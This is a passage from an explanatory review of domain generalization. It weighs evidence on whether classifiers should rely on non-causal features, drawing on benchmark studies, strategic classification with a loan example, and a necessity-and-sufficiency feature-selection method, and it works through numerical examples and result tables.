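Comparisons of many models on one task give similar results. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller and colleagues, 2021) found that accuracy on new data rose linearly with accuracy on familiar data. This held for camera-trap images, variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, and a synthetic task of estimating an object's pose.

This looks like evidence against the importance of shortcuts. If models differed mainly in how much they used a shortcut, those that did better on familiar data should do worse on new data. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, similarly conjecture that failures from spurious correlations may be less pronounced in practice. They showed that wrong labels in the training data make standard training depend more on spurious correlations, and that specialised methods resist this in synthetic experiments, but these methods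 did not reliably do better on real benchmarks.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from the same pattern. They argue that many popular benchmarks cannot measure the benefit of removing a spurious correlation because they don't include shifts in which the correlation does real harm. According to a related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the non-causal correlation in a suitable benchmark must reverse in the new data or become weak enough relative to the noise.

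The two-feature example shows why the size of the change matters. The table compares classifiers of the form *c* + *ws*, which differ only in the weight *w* on the non-causal feature *s*. It gives their accuracy on familiar data, in a domain where *s* follows the label half as strongly (its mean is *y*/2 instead of *y*), and in a domain where the link between *s* and the label reverses.

| Weight on *s* | Familiar data | Link halved | Link reversed |
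|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| **1** | 96.3% | 91.0% | 50.0% |
| **2** | 98.3% | 92.1% | 24.0% |
| **4** | 98.7% | 91.0% | 9.0% |

When the link halves, accuracy on new data mostly rises with accuracy on familiar data, even though the better classifiers rely heavily on *s*. The order of the classifiers reverses when the link itself reverses. The classifier with a weight of 4 does worse than one that ignores *s* only if the link falls below about 31 per cent of its original strength. An upward line therefore shows that relying on shortcuts did little harm under that shift, but not how much the models rely on them. Real models also differ in how well they recognise the causal feature, and recognising it better raises both accuracies.

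Rejecting benchmarks because standard training does well on them risks circularity, since no benchmark could then count against causal methods. Researchers can avoid this by checking the condition on the correlation directly, measuring how the non-causal feature relates to the label in the old and new data. They can't do this for a dataset whose non-causal features are unknown.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced OODSelect, a method that searches a benchmark's new data for subsets in which the upward line breaks down. It found such subsets in several widely used benchmarks. Averaging over all new examples had hidden them, much as average accuracy hides the failures on blond men in CelebA. Because the method searches for exceptions, some of the subsets could be accidents of selection,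 but they are also semantically coherent, which would be unlikely by chance.

New datasets can also contain the same shortcuts as the old ones. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, compared question-answering models' results on new datasets with direct measurements of the models' reliance on known shortcuts. Results on some of the new datasets reflected this reliance less accurately than an ordinary test on data like the training data. The researchers partly attribute this to shortcuts that work in both the old and the new datasets.

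The two sides disagree mainly about how well the benchmarks represent real distribution shifts. Standard training is the sensible default if most real shifts resemble these benchmarks, but if real shifts sometimes reverse a correlation, the benchmarks leave out the cases that matter most. Testing more models on the same benchmarks cannot settle this, because it does not measure how often correlations reverse where people use classifiers.

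### Lost information and changed meaning

Ignoring a non-causal feature loses information, while using it risks error if its relationship to the outcome changes. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, measure both effects in strategic classification, where people change their own features to get a better decision. In their example, a bank predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. Income affects repayment. Education only correlates with repayment, because a hidden factor, socioeconomic status, influences both. An applicant who raises their income becomes more likely to repay, but one who acquires a certificate to impress the bank does not.

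Let *g* be an applicant's true probability of repaying, given income and the hidden factor. Let *f* be the classifier that the bank trained on old data, and *f*\* the best classifier using the same features once applicants have responded to *f*. The average loss after they respond is

E[KL(*g*‖*f*\*)] + (E[KL(*g*‖*f*)] − E[KL(*g*‖*f*\*)]) + E[*H*(*g*)].

KL is the extra loss from predicting one probability when another is true, and *H* is the uncertainty that remains even if one knows *g*. The first term, the incomplete information error, is the loss from not observing the hidden factor. The term in brackets, the transfer error, is the loss from using a classifier that the change has made out of date.

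A classifier that uses only income has no transfer error in this model, because the relation between income and repayment stays the same. Its incomplete information error is the mutual information between repayment and the hidden factor, given income. This error can't exceed the entropy of the hidden factor. Adding education reduces it, because education provides information about socioeconomic status, but also introduces transfer error, which has no upper limit.

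Suppose the bank approves anyone whose predicted probability of repaying is at least 90 per cent, and applicants who game the system do just enough to reach that threshold. If only half of them repay, and the best new classifier would give each of them a 50 per cent probability, the transfer error is 0.74 bits per applicant. It rises to 2.33 bits with a threshold of 99 per cent and 3.98 bits with 99.9 per cent, because the old classifier's predictions for these applicants are further from the 50 per cent who repay.

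The guarantee for causal features has two limitations. If the hidden factor is equally likely to take either of two values, its entropy is 1 bit, and so is the upper limit on the causal classifier's loss. Answering "50 per cent" for everybody gives the same loss as that limit, although the classifier's actual loss may be much lower. The guarantee also assumes that the distribution of the hidden factor stays the same. That distribution may differ at hospitals with different patients, which can also change the relation between the causal features and the label.

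In simulations by Góis and colleagues, which classifier did better depended on which features were easier to change. When education-like features were much easier to change than causal ones, applicants changed them, and the classifier that used all features did much worse than the causal one. When causal features were much easier to change, the non-causal feature remained a good sign of the hidden factor, and using it gave a slight advantage. Larger changes did not always favour the causal classifier, but they did so more reliably when the hidden factor mattered only over a limited range of the causal feature.

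In that case, causal classifiers can even become perfect. Suppose the causal feature runs from −1 to 1, and an applicant repays if it is at least 0, or at least −0.5 if a hidden factor is favourable. If the bank approves everyone at 0 or above and applicants can raise the feature by 0.5, those between −0.5 and 0 move up to 0, where they are sure to repay, so the bank makes no errors. The best linear classifier uses both features when applicants can move slightly less than a third of a unit, but only the causal one when they can move further.

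All this evidence comes from simulations. One set used real incomes and ages from a credit dataset, but the researchers generated the hidden factor and the repayments. They also assumed that applicants change their age, the non-causal feature, which real applicants can hardly do.

The trade-off still helps to explain the other comparisons. People in Nastl and Hardt's datasets had no reason to change their answers to fool a classifier, so transfer error was probably small and the lost information mattered more. Habitat is similar, since randomising it lowered scores even at new cameras. A new hospital's stain is an intermediate case, because nobody chooses it to mislead the classifier but it can differ greatly from the old stain. If the hospital can label enough new slides and retrain, the transfer error disappears and the hospital can use more features.

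### Necessity and sufficiency

The non-causal features discussed so far help prediction, but their relation to the label might change between domains. Cheng and Li (2026) point out in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* that a feature can also stay the same in every domain and not help prediction. An example would be a mark that image processing leaves on every picture. A method that looks only for invariance could keep this mark.

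Their alternative divides a network's representation into segments and tests each one by intervention. To test necessity, they replace the segment with one from another image and measure how often the classifier is still right (NC). To test sufficiency, they keep the segment, replace everything else, and measure how often the classifier is wrong (SF). A useful segment has low values of both. The score for segment *k* is

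−max SF<sup>(*k*)</sup> − max NC<sup>(*k*)</sup>,

where each maximum is over the training domains, so a segment has to work in all of them. They then train a new classifier on the few segments with the highest scores. An optional third term penalises segments whose replacement changes the predictions. This seems to work against the necessity test, which rewards exactly such changes.

The models for handwritten digits were trained on clean, noisy, blurred and low-contrast images and tested on four other versions. PACS contains art, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Each of its six tests uses two of these styles for training and the other two for testing. CaSN is an earlier method that also uses necessity and sufficiency.

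| Accuracy | Standard training | CaSN | Selected segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rotated digits** | 92.8% | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| **Inverted digits** | 9.8% | 39.3% | 85.4% |
| **Thickened digits** | 90.7% | 96.4% | 94.7% |
| **Thinned digits** | 38.4% | 59.0% | 75.8% |
| **PACS, average of six tests** | 83.5% | 85.7% | 91.4% |

The digit results use the three highest-scoring segments. The largest gain came from inversion, which swaps black and white but leaves the shape unchanged. The method also had the highest accuracy in five of the six PACS tests. In the sixth, where models were trained on art and cartoons, it scored 91.4 per cent, while a method that aligns the domains' representations scored 92.6 per cent. Training on randomly chosen segments would be a useful control, since using fewer segments might improve accuracy by itself.

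It is less clear that the scores identify causal features. They measure which features a classifier's correct predictions depend on, and these can include shortcuts. For example, on its training data, the rule *c* + 4*s* is still right 94.9 per cent of the time after *c* is replaced, and wrong 46.1 per cent of the time when only *c* is preserved, so *c* scores −1.41. For *s* the figures are 53.9 and 5.1 per cent, giving a score of −0.59, so the test would select *s*, the non-causal feature.

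Taking the worst training domain can prevent this, but only if the shortcut fails badly enough in at least one training domain. Cheng and Li's theorem that causal segments score higher assumes that the link between the non-causal factors and the label varies across domains, and that causal and non-causal information mostly occupy different segments. If the slides come from three hospitals that all stain tumours darker, the first assumption could fail and the stain could pass both tests.

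### Average benefit and worst cases

Nastl and Hardt's results are strong evidence for using every feature as a single default for many ordinary tabular tasks. They are much weaker evidence about rare failures. Causal features won in none of the 16 tasks. Even if these were a random sample of ordinary tabular tasks, causal features could still win in up to 17 per cent of all such tasks, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The tasks are not a random sample, so the true uncertainty is greater.

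The sizes of the gains and losses also matter. In the two-feature example, using *s* raises accuracy by 14.6 percentage points in a domain where the link holds and lowers it by 75.1 points in one where the link reverses. If the link reverses in 10 per cent of domains, using *s* raises average accuracy from 84.1 to 89.7 per cent, and it continues to improve the average as long as the link reverses in fewer than about 16 per cent of domains. A company that runs the classifier at a hundred hospitals might accept the 89.7 per cent average, even though about nine in ten diagnoses would be wrong at ten of those hospitals.
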